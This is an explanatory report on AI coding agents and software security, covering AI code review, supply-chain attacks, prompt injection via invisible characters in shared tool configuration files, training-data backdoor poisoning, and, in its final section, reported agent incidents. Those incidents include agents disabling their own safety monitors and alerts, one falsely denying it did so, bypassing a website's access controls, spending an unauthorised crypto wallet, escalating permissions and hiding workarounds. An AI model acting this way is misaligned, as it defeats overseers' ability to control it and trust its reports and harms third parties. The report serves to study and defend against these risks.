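Anthropic's Claude Code team has gone further than most in handing code review to AI. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in the chat service Slack, lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes Claude's role across the company as "primary creator and reviewer".

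*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) describes a process in which Claude builds the program and runs the tests before opening a pull request. A second agent then reads the change without seeing the conversation that produced it.

Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the tool posts only those that pass the vote, ranked by severity. A separate security review follows. Nobody can merge the change while findings from either review are open or the required automated tests are failing.

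A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the program, including billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests, according to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026). After a change is merged, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch a feature off or undo a change.

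The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, and that person can be the author. Traditional review exists to get a second person's opinion, so this is a large change in what "review" means. Wang and the co-authors argue that asking whether a human read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. That is a fair point about defects, since a tired reviewer can approve 40 changes in a morning without making any of them safer.

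Between June and September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the revert share had fallen by 40%, the team would still have reverted about 20% more changes than before. The team also tracks incidents, which is better than relying on reverts alone. But without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the review process and how much from better models or easier changes.

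The process has had failures. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that the team acknowledges it still lacks one control.

The same article reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the program. People rarely know all of a large program, but review used to mean that at least two people had read each part. Some of the automated checks can replace reviewers in finding bugs, but they don't give anyone the knowledge of the code needed to work out why the automated tools failed.

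### How often are AI reviewers right?

Anthropic began selling a team of reviewing agents in March 2026. In Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the company said that many pull requests were getting skims when they needed deep reads. panicdev summarises the results it reported from its own use:

- The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.
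- The agents found problems in 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 each.
- Fewer than 1% of findings were false alarms.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they leave out the detection rate, the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bugs would raise very few false alarms but still miss most of the important ones. Detection is hard to measure on real code because nobody has a full list of the bugs. The Claude Code team turns each past incident into a test case and accepts a change to its reviewer only if the score improves. This method is sensible, but it can include only bugs that somebody eventually found. He et al. say that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

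Cost affects how deep the reviews can be. When Anthropic launched its review tool, each review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 per pull request. Cloudflare's reviews cost $1.19 on average, and it ran 131,246 in a month, for a total of about $156,000. At $20 each, they would have cost about $2.6 million.

When serious defects are rare, most of the changes an AI reviewer flags can be false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 changes have a serious defect, and that the reviewer catches 90% of defective changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It catches 9 defective changes, misses 1, and flags about 50 of the 990 sound changes. A person who checks all 59 or so flagged changes will find that about 5 out of 6 are fine, and may well start to dismiss the flags.

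A second reviewer with the same rates helps, but how much depends on whether the two make the same mistakes and what the team does when they disagree.

| Arrangement | Defects missed, of 10 | Sound changes flagged, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1 | about 50 |
| Either of two can flag a change, independent errors | 0.1 | about 97 |
| Either can flag, but the second misses 80% of what the first misses | 0.8 | 50 to 99 |
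| Both must agree, independent errors | 1.9 | 2 or 3 |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second catches 90% of the defects that the first missed. If the second also misses 80% of those defects, the team pays for two reviews but gets little more protection than from one. Voting removes nearly all the false alarms, as the bottom row shows, but it also discards some real bugs that only one reviewer found.

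Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. At the rates in this example, two reviewers checking 30,000 changes a day would let through 3 serious defects a day if the reviewers were independent, and 24 if they shared most of their blind spots.

AI review hasn't made the volume of work manageable either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which only 1% of developers had no experience of AI review, but using it was not associated with fewer difficulties from the volume of code. Interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much code to read. Some of the time it saves is spent checking its output, since 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. Anthropic is still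 trying to reduce the backlog, and in November 2026 it launched a beta of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

### Why a model and its reviewer miss the same bugs

Two copies of a model have the same training, so if one has never learned that a certain function fails on leap days, the other hasn't either. They are also likely to misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Suppose a shop asks for a 10% discount on "the total" and means the price before tax. A model that takes it to mean the price after tax may write both the code and the tests that way, and then approve the result.

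The developer paddo noticed that every reviewer in the Claude Code team's published process is Claude, and that votes from one model aren't independent. In paddo's own tests, Claude Opus failed the same two checks on one change in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. An OpenAI model dropped the same instruction in run after run.

paddo's usual routine is to have Claude review a change, get a second review from another company's model, and then have Claude check the second reviewer's findings. Logs from five weeks include 51 cases in which the other model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. The bugs included a refund that the program counted twice after a payment service timed out, and a file path that let one user read another's files. About a quarter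 of the other models' findings were wrong.

This is useful evidence that one pass by Claude misses a lot, but it doesn't show that the second reviewer has to be a different model. To test that, paddo would have needed to run Claude twice on the same changes and count what the second pass found. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark". One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases, some code changed between the two reviews, and Claude's reviews ran at only medium effort.

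Letting Claude make the final decision also has a weakness. If Claude can't detect a certain kind of bug, it may reject a correct report of one, and that report would then appear in the logs as a false alarm.

Using a different company's model to review the code is still an easy remedy, and probably a good one. The two models' errors won't be fully independent, because the companies train on much of the same public code. On one of paddo's test changes, no company's model passed.

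A newer model can help in the same way. The cloud company Tenki, which has a commercial interest in reviewers that don't depend on one supplier, discusses a bug in Claude Code that Claude Opus 4.6 would have missed in review. Opus 4.7 could have caught it, but did not exist when the bug was introduced. A team could therefore ask each new model to re-review its most important old code, though this would add to the findings that somebody has to check.

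Other remedies change what the reviewer sees or does. The Claude Code team gives the reviewer a fresh context without the author's reasoning, which should help when that reasoning was persuasive but wrong. A fresh context doesn't fill gaps in the model's knowledge, but running the program can reveal errors those gaps cause, because whether it crashes doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

People who read the code themselves have different blind spots from models. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 79% of developers use AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. This saves a lot of time, and the AI may well explain the code correctly, but a reviewer who sees only the parts the AI points out will tend to miss what the AI missed. For risky changes, it would be safer for the reviewer to read the code before looking at the AI's comments.

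### What a proof can add

A formal proof avoids the problem of shared blind spots because the final check doesn't depend on judgement. The method requires a specification in mathematical language, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A proof checker, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then goes through each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, so even an unreliable AI can write it.

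The main obstacle to formal verification has been that a proof can take much longer to write than the program it covers. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) describes formal verification as too slow and computationally demanding for modern language models, but that objection applies to proofs about the model itself, with its billions of learned numbers. The program that a model writes is far smaller and has exact rules. AI systems can now write mathematical proofs that are much too long for a person to read, and a computer can check them. If they get as good at proofs about software, teams could verify many programs that used to require too much work to verify.

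The hard part would then be writing the specification. Suppose the one for the login page reads, "If a user enters the correct password, the page lets them in." The page with the leftover second password satisfies this, so it can be proved correct. If the specification used "if and only if" instead, no valid proof would exist, and the search for one would expose the problem. Even that version would still allow the page to save everybody's password in a public file or accept a million guesses a minute. Somebody has to think of each such requirement and add it to the specification.

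If one model writes both the program and the specification, it may put the same misunderstanding into each, and a proof that the two agree won't reveal the mistake. So people should focus on reading the specification, which is often much shorter than the code, though it can be harder to read. Many requests, such as making a checkout page easy to use, can't be specified precisely enough for a proof.

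Proof looks most promising where a short rule could prevent a lot of damage. Two of the bugs in paddo's logs broke such rules: a shop should never refund more than the customer paid, and a program should never open a file outside the user's folder. A proof that the code follows either rule would cover cases no tester thought of.

But the refund bug appeared only when an outside payment service failed to answer in time. If the specification had included the assumption that the service always answers, the proof would have succeeded and the customer would still have been refunded twice. Likewise, unless somebody has also verified every piece of outside code that a program uses, the proof depends on the assumption that the unverified code works as promised.

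## How does automated programming change the security of the software supply chain?

Most programs contain far more outside code than code their own developers wrote. The software supply chain is everything this code passes through on its way to a user, including the people who write it, the sites that distribute it and the machines that assemble it. An attacker who can't break into a company may still be able to tamper with something the company installs.

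### From a charting library to a sales page

Suppose a company's coding agent needs a charting library for a sales page. The library's maintainers, who may be volunteers, keep its source code on a site such as GitHub. They publish each version to a package registry, a public site where anyone can install it. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone with an email address can publish to either, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

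The agent installs the library with one command. But the library needs other packages, and those need others, so the command may install dozens. A build system combines these packages with the company's own code, and the result runs on the company's servers or in customers' browsers. Each step automatically uses what the previous step produced, usually without anyone reading it.

One compromised link can therefore reach many users. Attackers got into the build system of SolarWinds, which makes network software, and added malicious code to an update. SolarWinds signed the update as usual, and it went to about 18,000 organisations, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In 2024, an attacker who had become a trusted maintainer of the compression tool XZ Utils added hidden code to it that could give access to other people's computers. Nearly 30,000 packages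 for the Debian and Ubuntu operating systems depended on the affected library, but an engineer noticed the problem before most users had installed the bad version.

The risk also grows with the number of dependencies. If attackers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting any given package in a year, a program with 10 packages has a 0.1% chance of including a corrupted one, and a program with 1,000 packages has about a 10% chance.

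### What changes when an agent does the installing

People also install packages they haven't read, but more slowly than coding agents do. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that start work on their own. In the researchers' view, security changes greatly when an agent begins to run commands itself, because a mistake can then harm the programmer's computer. It changes greatly again when people stop approving individual steps and review only the finished pull request.

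Many packages can run their own code during installation, so malicious code may have finished running before a reviewer sees the new dependency. A sandbox limits what that code can reach, but many agents run without a strict one.

The agent's computer is also worth attacking because it may hold passwords for the company's code and cloud services, along with the key the agent uses to contact its model. Vyskočil and colleagues note that in March 2026, attackers who had tampered with LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models, tried to steal such keys. They also mention attacks that year on Mistral's client software and on Axios, a widely used web library.

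Agents could make the software supply chain safer in some ways. An agent can check a package's age, maintainers and download count before every installation, which few people have the patience to do. It can also write a simple function itself instead of adding a dependency for it. But someone has to set the agent up to do this, and the code it writes needs review too.

### Packages that exist only in a model's answer

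A language model sometimes recommends a nonexistent package because its name sounds plausible. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, someone registers that name, fills the package with malware, and waits for people to install it on the model's advice.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package mentions from commercial models were invented, and 21.7% of those from open models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models. Their rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so open models may have caught up, but the best commercial models had hardly improved.

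All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several AI companies at once, though the registries' rules block some of the names.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited these invented package names much so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names. At least one of these packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If the models mentioned the registered names as often as the other invented ones, about one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered after a model invented its name, and many of those packages may be harmless.

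Churilov's list of the 104 names was accidentally public during those months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the experiment could have detected only a large one. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used to distribute malware.

These models answered from memory. A coding agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can look for the right one. This protects the agent only until an attacker registers the name, because the installation then succeeds.

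### A worm in the package registry

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys, sent them to the attacker and posted them in a public GitHub repository. It then logged in to npm as the programmer and infected more packages, according to *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) by NCSC, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency. Anyone who installed those packages could become the next victim.

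The worm infected more than 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), from the CERT Coordination Center, reports that some of them came from CrowdStrike, a security company.

A new version in November infected 796 packages with a total of more than 20 million downloads a week. The download figure measures the packages' popularity, and the number of infected computers may have been much smaller. If this version could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it would destroy the user's files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as conventional malware and warns against treating it as evidence of a hidden flaw inside an AI model.

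The worm didn't need coding agents to spread, but they would help it. It depended on frequent software installations and on computers that held useful passwords, and a company that runs hundreds of agents may have plenty of both.

### Attacks through the coding tool

The coding tool is part of the supply chain, and criminals can exploit its popularity to spread malware. In March 2026, criminals got a fake installation page for Claude Code to the top of Google's search results, according to AAP's *Bybit Uncovers AI-Assisted macOS Malware Campaign Targeting Users Searching for Claude Code*, a press release from a cryptocurrency exchange. The page installed malware that stole passwords and looked for cryptocurrency.

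Genuine tools also have security flaws. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite security researcher Ari Marzouk, who reported more than 30 vulnerabilities in over ten AI coding tools in December 2025. Some would have let an outsider run code on the programmer's computer.

An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the text a tool reads, without tampering with the tool itself. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over other text in the prompt, but models sometimes follow the other text anyway. For example, an attacker could file a bug report that describes a fault and includes an instruction for the agent to add a certain package.

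In March 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that hidden instructions in a file could manipulate AI coding tools even when a person had looked at the file. Programmers often keep standing instructions for these tools in a configuration file that they share with the rest of the project. Pillar added instructions to such a file using characters that are invisible on the screen but that a model can read. The hidden text influenced the code that two popular tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, then suggested. These demonstrations by researchers show that the attack is possible, but they don't measure how often criminals use it.

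An agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Removing any of the three stops an injected instruction from leaking the data, but the instruction could still make the agent change the code.

A company could add another model to look for suspicious instructions, but Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an attacker who can trick one model may be able to trick both. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences depend on a model's judgement. They call for the software around an agent to enforce limits on its authority. These limits are less flexible, but an attacker can't bypass them by tricking the model.

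### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. They needed only about 20 minutes, according to Sabin (2026), in *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist*. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Binance's incident report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes five months of preparation:

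- **June:** An engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, installed a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.
- **September:** A fake recruiter approached another engineer and, after several interviews, sent a coding test that contained malware.
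- **20 October:** The attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** Using stolen passwords, they ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from the wallets.

Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no sign that the wallets' secret keys had leaked. The thieves apparently didn't need the keys, because they could get Binance's own service to approve the transfers.

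People disagree about how much AI had to do with the theft. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who built software by describing it to an AI. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the tampered program was Homebrew, an ordinary installer that programmers use for all kinds of software. The engineer had found it through a malicious advertisement, and someone installing software unrelated to AI could have made the same mistake.

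Other experts suspect that the thieves used AI to research their targets and deceive employees, as Constantin reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026). They infer this from how complex and precise recent attacks have been, but nobody has confirmed it.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the victim's AI was new and that the rest of the attack used familiar tricks: "None of it required a model." His view is nearly the opposite of the other experts', but it doesn't contradict them, since thieves may use AI for work they could have done without it.

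Segal's explanation fits the public evidence best, but the role of Binance's own tool depends on what permissions it had. If it had no more access than the engineer, it may only have saved the thieves some time. If it could reach the other developers' systems and the engineer couldn't, it was the weak point. A company can check whether its own AI tools have access that their users lack before an attack happens.

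Segal also suggests that programmers run unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine. That could have kept the malware in the coding test away from the engineer's work computer.

### Poisoning what a model learns from

An attacker can also interfere much earlier, by poisoning the text and code that a developer collects to train a model. Much of this data comes from public websites where anyone can post. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger phrase.

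In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

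The study found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much data as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which becomes very difficult as models grow.

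Anyone could write 250 documents, so this finding removes what had seemed a strong natural defence. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that does little harm, and leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The experiments didn't show that the same number of documents would teach a model something more complicated, such as adding a security hole to login pages for one company. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the behaviour would have to survive the model's later training.

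### A compiler that passes on a hidden flaw

In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust," Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described how to use a compiler to hide a flaw where no reader of source code could find it. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can run. The old version of a compiler usually translates the new version, and Thompson's method exploits this.

Thompson first changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. Anyone who reads the source code could notice this, so he adds a second instruction that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates a compiler. He translates this version once and then deletes both changes from the source code. Although the source is now clean, the working compiler still contains them and will add them to every later compiler it translates.

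The result is the same kind of security hole as the second password on the login page in the previous section. A careful reviewer could have found that password in the code, but in Thompson's example, the source code of both the login program and the compiler is flawless.

AI models now help make their successors by writing training examples, scoring answers and programming the training software. A flawed model might therefore pass on its flaw, even if people inspected the training software and found nothing wrong. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) demonstrated something like this. The researchers gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists containing only numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy also came to prefer owls.

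Still, the analogy is imperfect. A compiler applies its hidden instructions exactly every time, whereas training is statistical and mixes a model's output with a lot of other material. The owl preference generally didn't spread between models with different starting points. If a flaw had an even chance of surviving each generation, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of surviving four. But a flaw that helped a model get high scores might grow stronger with each generation, which can't happen to Thompson's password.

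Someone also has to plant Thompson's flaw deliberately, whereas a model can learn reward hacking from ordinary training and pass it on without anyone intending it to.

Flaws in AI models fade more than the compiler analogy suggests, but they may also be harder to detect. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler devised a test for a compiler like Thompson's. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect is clean and the process is fully repeatable, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly. Nobody can do this with a leading AI model, because two training runs that start from different models will produce different results even if both are sound. Developers have to test the new model's behaviour instead, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger may never appear in a test.

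### What each defence can prove

The main defences against tampering each answer a narrow question, and none of them shows that the code is safe.

| Defence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | The installed file is the same one the team chose earlier | Whether that file was safe |
| Software bill of materials | Which listed components a program contains | Whether they are safe, and whether the list is complete |
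| Signed provenance | Which build system made a file, and from what source code | Whether the source code or the build system is sound |
| Reproducible builds | Independent builders get the same file from the same source code | Whether the source, or a tool they all used, has a hidden flaw |
| Records of model authorship | Which model wrote a change, if the record is accurate | Whether the change is correct |

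A team pins a version by recording exactly which release of a package it uses, often with a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Pinning would have protected a project from Shai-Hulud if the project had pinned clean versions and not updated during the outbreak. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* quotes advice to combine pinning with a waiting period before adopting new releases, so that others have time to discover problems. Neither measure helps if an agent invents a package name, installs a malicious package published under that name, and pins the malicious version.

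A software bill of materials is a list of a program's components. When a package turns out to be malicious, a company with accurate lists can quickly find every program that contains it, although the lists don't prevent attacks. They become more valuable as agents add dependencies that nobody remembers choosing.

The best-known standard for signed provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). At its lowest build level, a file comes with a record of how it was made. The next level requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and the highest requires the service to isolate builds from one another so that a malicious build can't easily forge its own record. If npm users had required provenance from each package's usual build system, they could have rejected releases that Shai-Hulud published directly with a stolen login. A worm that also took over the build system could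 still have produced valid records.

Signed provenance would have been less useful against the attack on SolarWinds, since the attackers were inside the build system. A reproducible build could have revealed the attack, because if an independent team had built the update from the intended source code, their file would have differed from the one SolarWinds distributed. But if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all produce the same bad file.

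Records of which model wrote which code are the newest and least reliable of these defences. Coding tools can add a note to each change, but a programmer can delete it or paste in code from another model. Even an incomplete record could help, though. If researchers discover that a certain model tends to mishandle passwords, a company could use the record to find and recheck some of that model's code. AI developers could also record which model wrote which training examples, so they know what to remove if a model turns out to have a flaw.

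### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Coding agents also help defenders, and a single repair to a popular library can protect every program that installs the new version. This is part of the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia, whose products many other companies build on.

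When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Goldstein reports in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that the oldest was 27 years old and that another was in a line of code that had passed five million tests. People had evidently missed these flaws for a long time, so the model was doing more than speeding up routine work.

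But 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired at that point. That figure dates from the project's first day, so it isn't a fair measure of the whole project, but it does show where the backlog forms. After a model finds a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and publish a new version. Everyone who depends on the code then has to install it. Coding agents can help with the first three steps, but they can't make the operator of a water system restart its equipment. Goldstein quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who points out that power plants and water systems often go years without updates because changing one part can make others fail.

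Agents also introduce new vulnerabilities. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications that people built mainly by describing them to an AI. More than 90% of the applications had at least one vulnerability. Without a similar audit of applications written by hand, we can't tell how much of this is due to AI.

Faster repairs also make it harder to follow the advice to wait before updating. When maintainers publish a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and a capable coding agent makes this considerably faster. A team that waits a week for every update may avoid another attack like Shai-Hulud but leave a known flaw unrepaired during that week. It could install security repairs immediately and wait only for other updates, but an attacker can label a malicious release as a security repair. Someone would still have to check what the new version changes,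 and an agent could do much of that reading if it worked in a sandbox without access to passwords.

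## Do coding agents overstep or sabotage, and how is that tested?

A coding agent can damage the software it works on even without an outside attacker. It may make a mistake, overstep (for instance, by using somebody else's password to finish faster), or sabotage the software by deliberately doing harm while appearing to help. Any of these can leave the same vulnerability in a program. Ordinary tests and tighter permissions work fairly well against mistakes and overstepping, but less well against an agent that is trying to get past them.

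### One action, several explanations

On 3 October 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the agent had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. If it thought the instruction covered the alerts, it made an error. If it knew it had no authority to switch them off and did so anyway to finish the repair, it overstepped. If it wanted to stop people from noticing some other harm, it committed sabotage.

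An investigator would expect different evidence in each case:

| Evidence | Error | Overstepping | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning | Doesn't mention the limit | Mentions the limit, then finds an excuse | May leave out the real plan |
| Usefulness for the task | None, or by accident | The action helps finish it | Often none |
| The agent's report afterwards | Honest, but perhaps wrong | Honest or evasive | Misleading |
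| The same task without the obstacle | Similar mistakes | The agent keeps to its limits | The harm continues |

An agent that broke a rule to finish its task may also hide what it did, so concealment alone doesn't prove sabotage. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception.

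Investigators can put an agent back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail, which they can't do with a person. In the alerts case, they could remove the instruction about the chat app. If the agent then left the alerts on every time, the instruction was probably the cause. If it switched them off as often as before, OpenAI would have more reason to worry.

An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence, but it can be incomplete. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it has little confidence that any leading model fully describes how it reasons. But it thinks a complicated plan would usually leave traces in the written reasoning, because models do better on complicated problems when they write out the steps.

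Users appear to report overstepping far more often than hidden backdoors. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 15 reports, or 0.4%, as hidden backdoors. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are much more likely to notice a deleted folder than a well-hidden backdoor.

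### Why the developer's own code matters most

Sabotage at an AI company could do more harm than elsewhere, because agents there work on the programs that train and test later models.

Suppose an agent runs an experiment on a new way to make models honest. It changes one line so that the program compares the wrong two models, and the method appears not to work. The tests still pass because they only check whether the code runs. The researchers drop a method that would have worked, and a year later the company trains a more powerful model without it.

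The *Alignment Risk Update* prioritizes this kind of harm, in which an agent's actions today make a later disaster more likely. Anthropic considers such harm very unlikely if people closely review an unreliable model's work, and more likely if models do major technical projects with little supervision, as a senior engineer would. By April, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview for tasks lasting hours or days, though they still reviewed important results. The model had the opportunity to take most of the actions that worried the company.

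A coding-first strategy tends to give an agent more ability and more opportunity to commit sabotage. The developer then relies more on the agent having no tendency to do so, which is harder to measure than ability or opportunity.

### The cases OpenAI published

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced regular public reports on model misbehaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The first six cases involved unreleased models that hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

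In one case that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website. The site refused the agent's first request, so it got around the access controls. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical, so the agent wasn't simply unaware of the limit. An automatic grader then marked some of the resulting answers as correct.

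OpenAI did not name the website. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Australia's Medicare health system, also in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The two accounts may describe the same event. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

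In another June case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet to complete a task. It reasoned that the wallet's details were public and the funds were "effectively abandoned". Both agents recognised a possible limit and went past it in a way that helped with the task, which fits overstepping better than error or sabotage.

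The cases involving safety monitors are harder to classify. Three days after the agent switched off the alerts, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told a programmer that it hadn't. The copied code may have lacked the monitor without the agent noticing, or the agent may have removed the monitor deliberately and lied about it. OpenAI has seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

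OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation for it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the two October cases arose in internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. Whatever the agents' reasons, losing a monitor removes evidence that would help explain their next action.

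The published cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because OpenAI hasn't said how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. The true number is probably higher than 19, because OpenAI learned of three of the four cases it added in October only months after they happened.

### Reckless shortcuts by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use the model widely. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that it hadn't known how much risk the model posed then.

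When early versions of the model hit a technical obstacle, they occasionally ignored instructions or common sense to get around it. They gave themselves more access, destroyed things while cleaning up, or did much more than the user had asked for. In two incidents, the model accidentally deleted many other jobs running on the company's computers.

The model was usually open about what it did. Anthropic's monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs. The system card describes one case in which the model hid that it had worked around its permissions, and another in which it hid that it had seen the correct answer to a problem.

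Anthropic responded by creating new training environments that penalised these shortcuts. The environments gave no reward for finishing the task, because a reward might have taught the model to take the same shortcuts more secretly. In some environments, the record already contained a bad action, and the model had to learn to admit it and avoid making things worse. All the severe incidents came from model versions that predated some of the most effective training changes.

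### How often do agents cheat in tests?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs agents through 25 ordinary tasks that offer a way to cheat. It publishes the share of runs in which each agent cheated in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One task asks the agent to free space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

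| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

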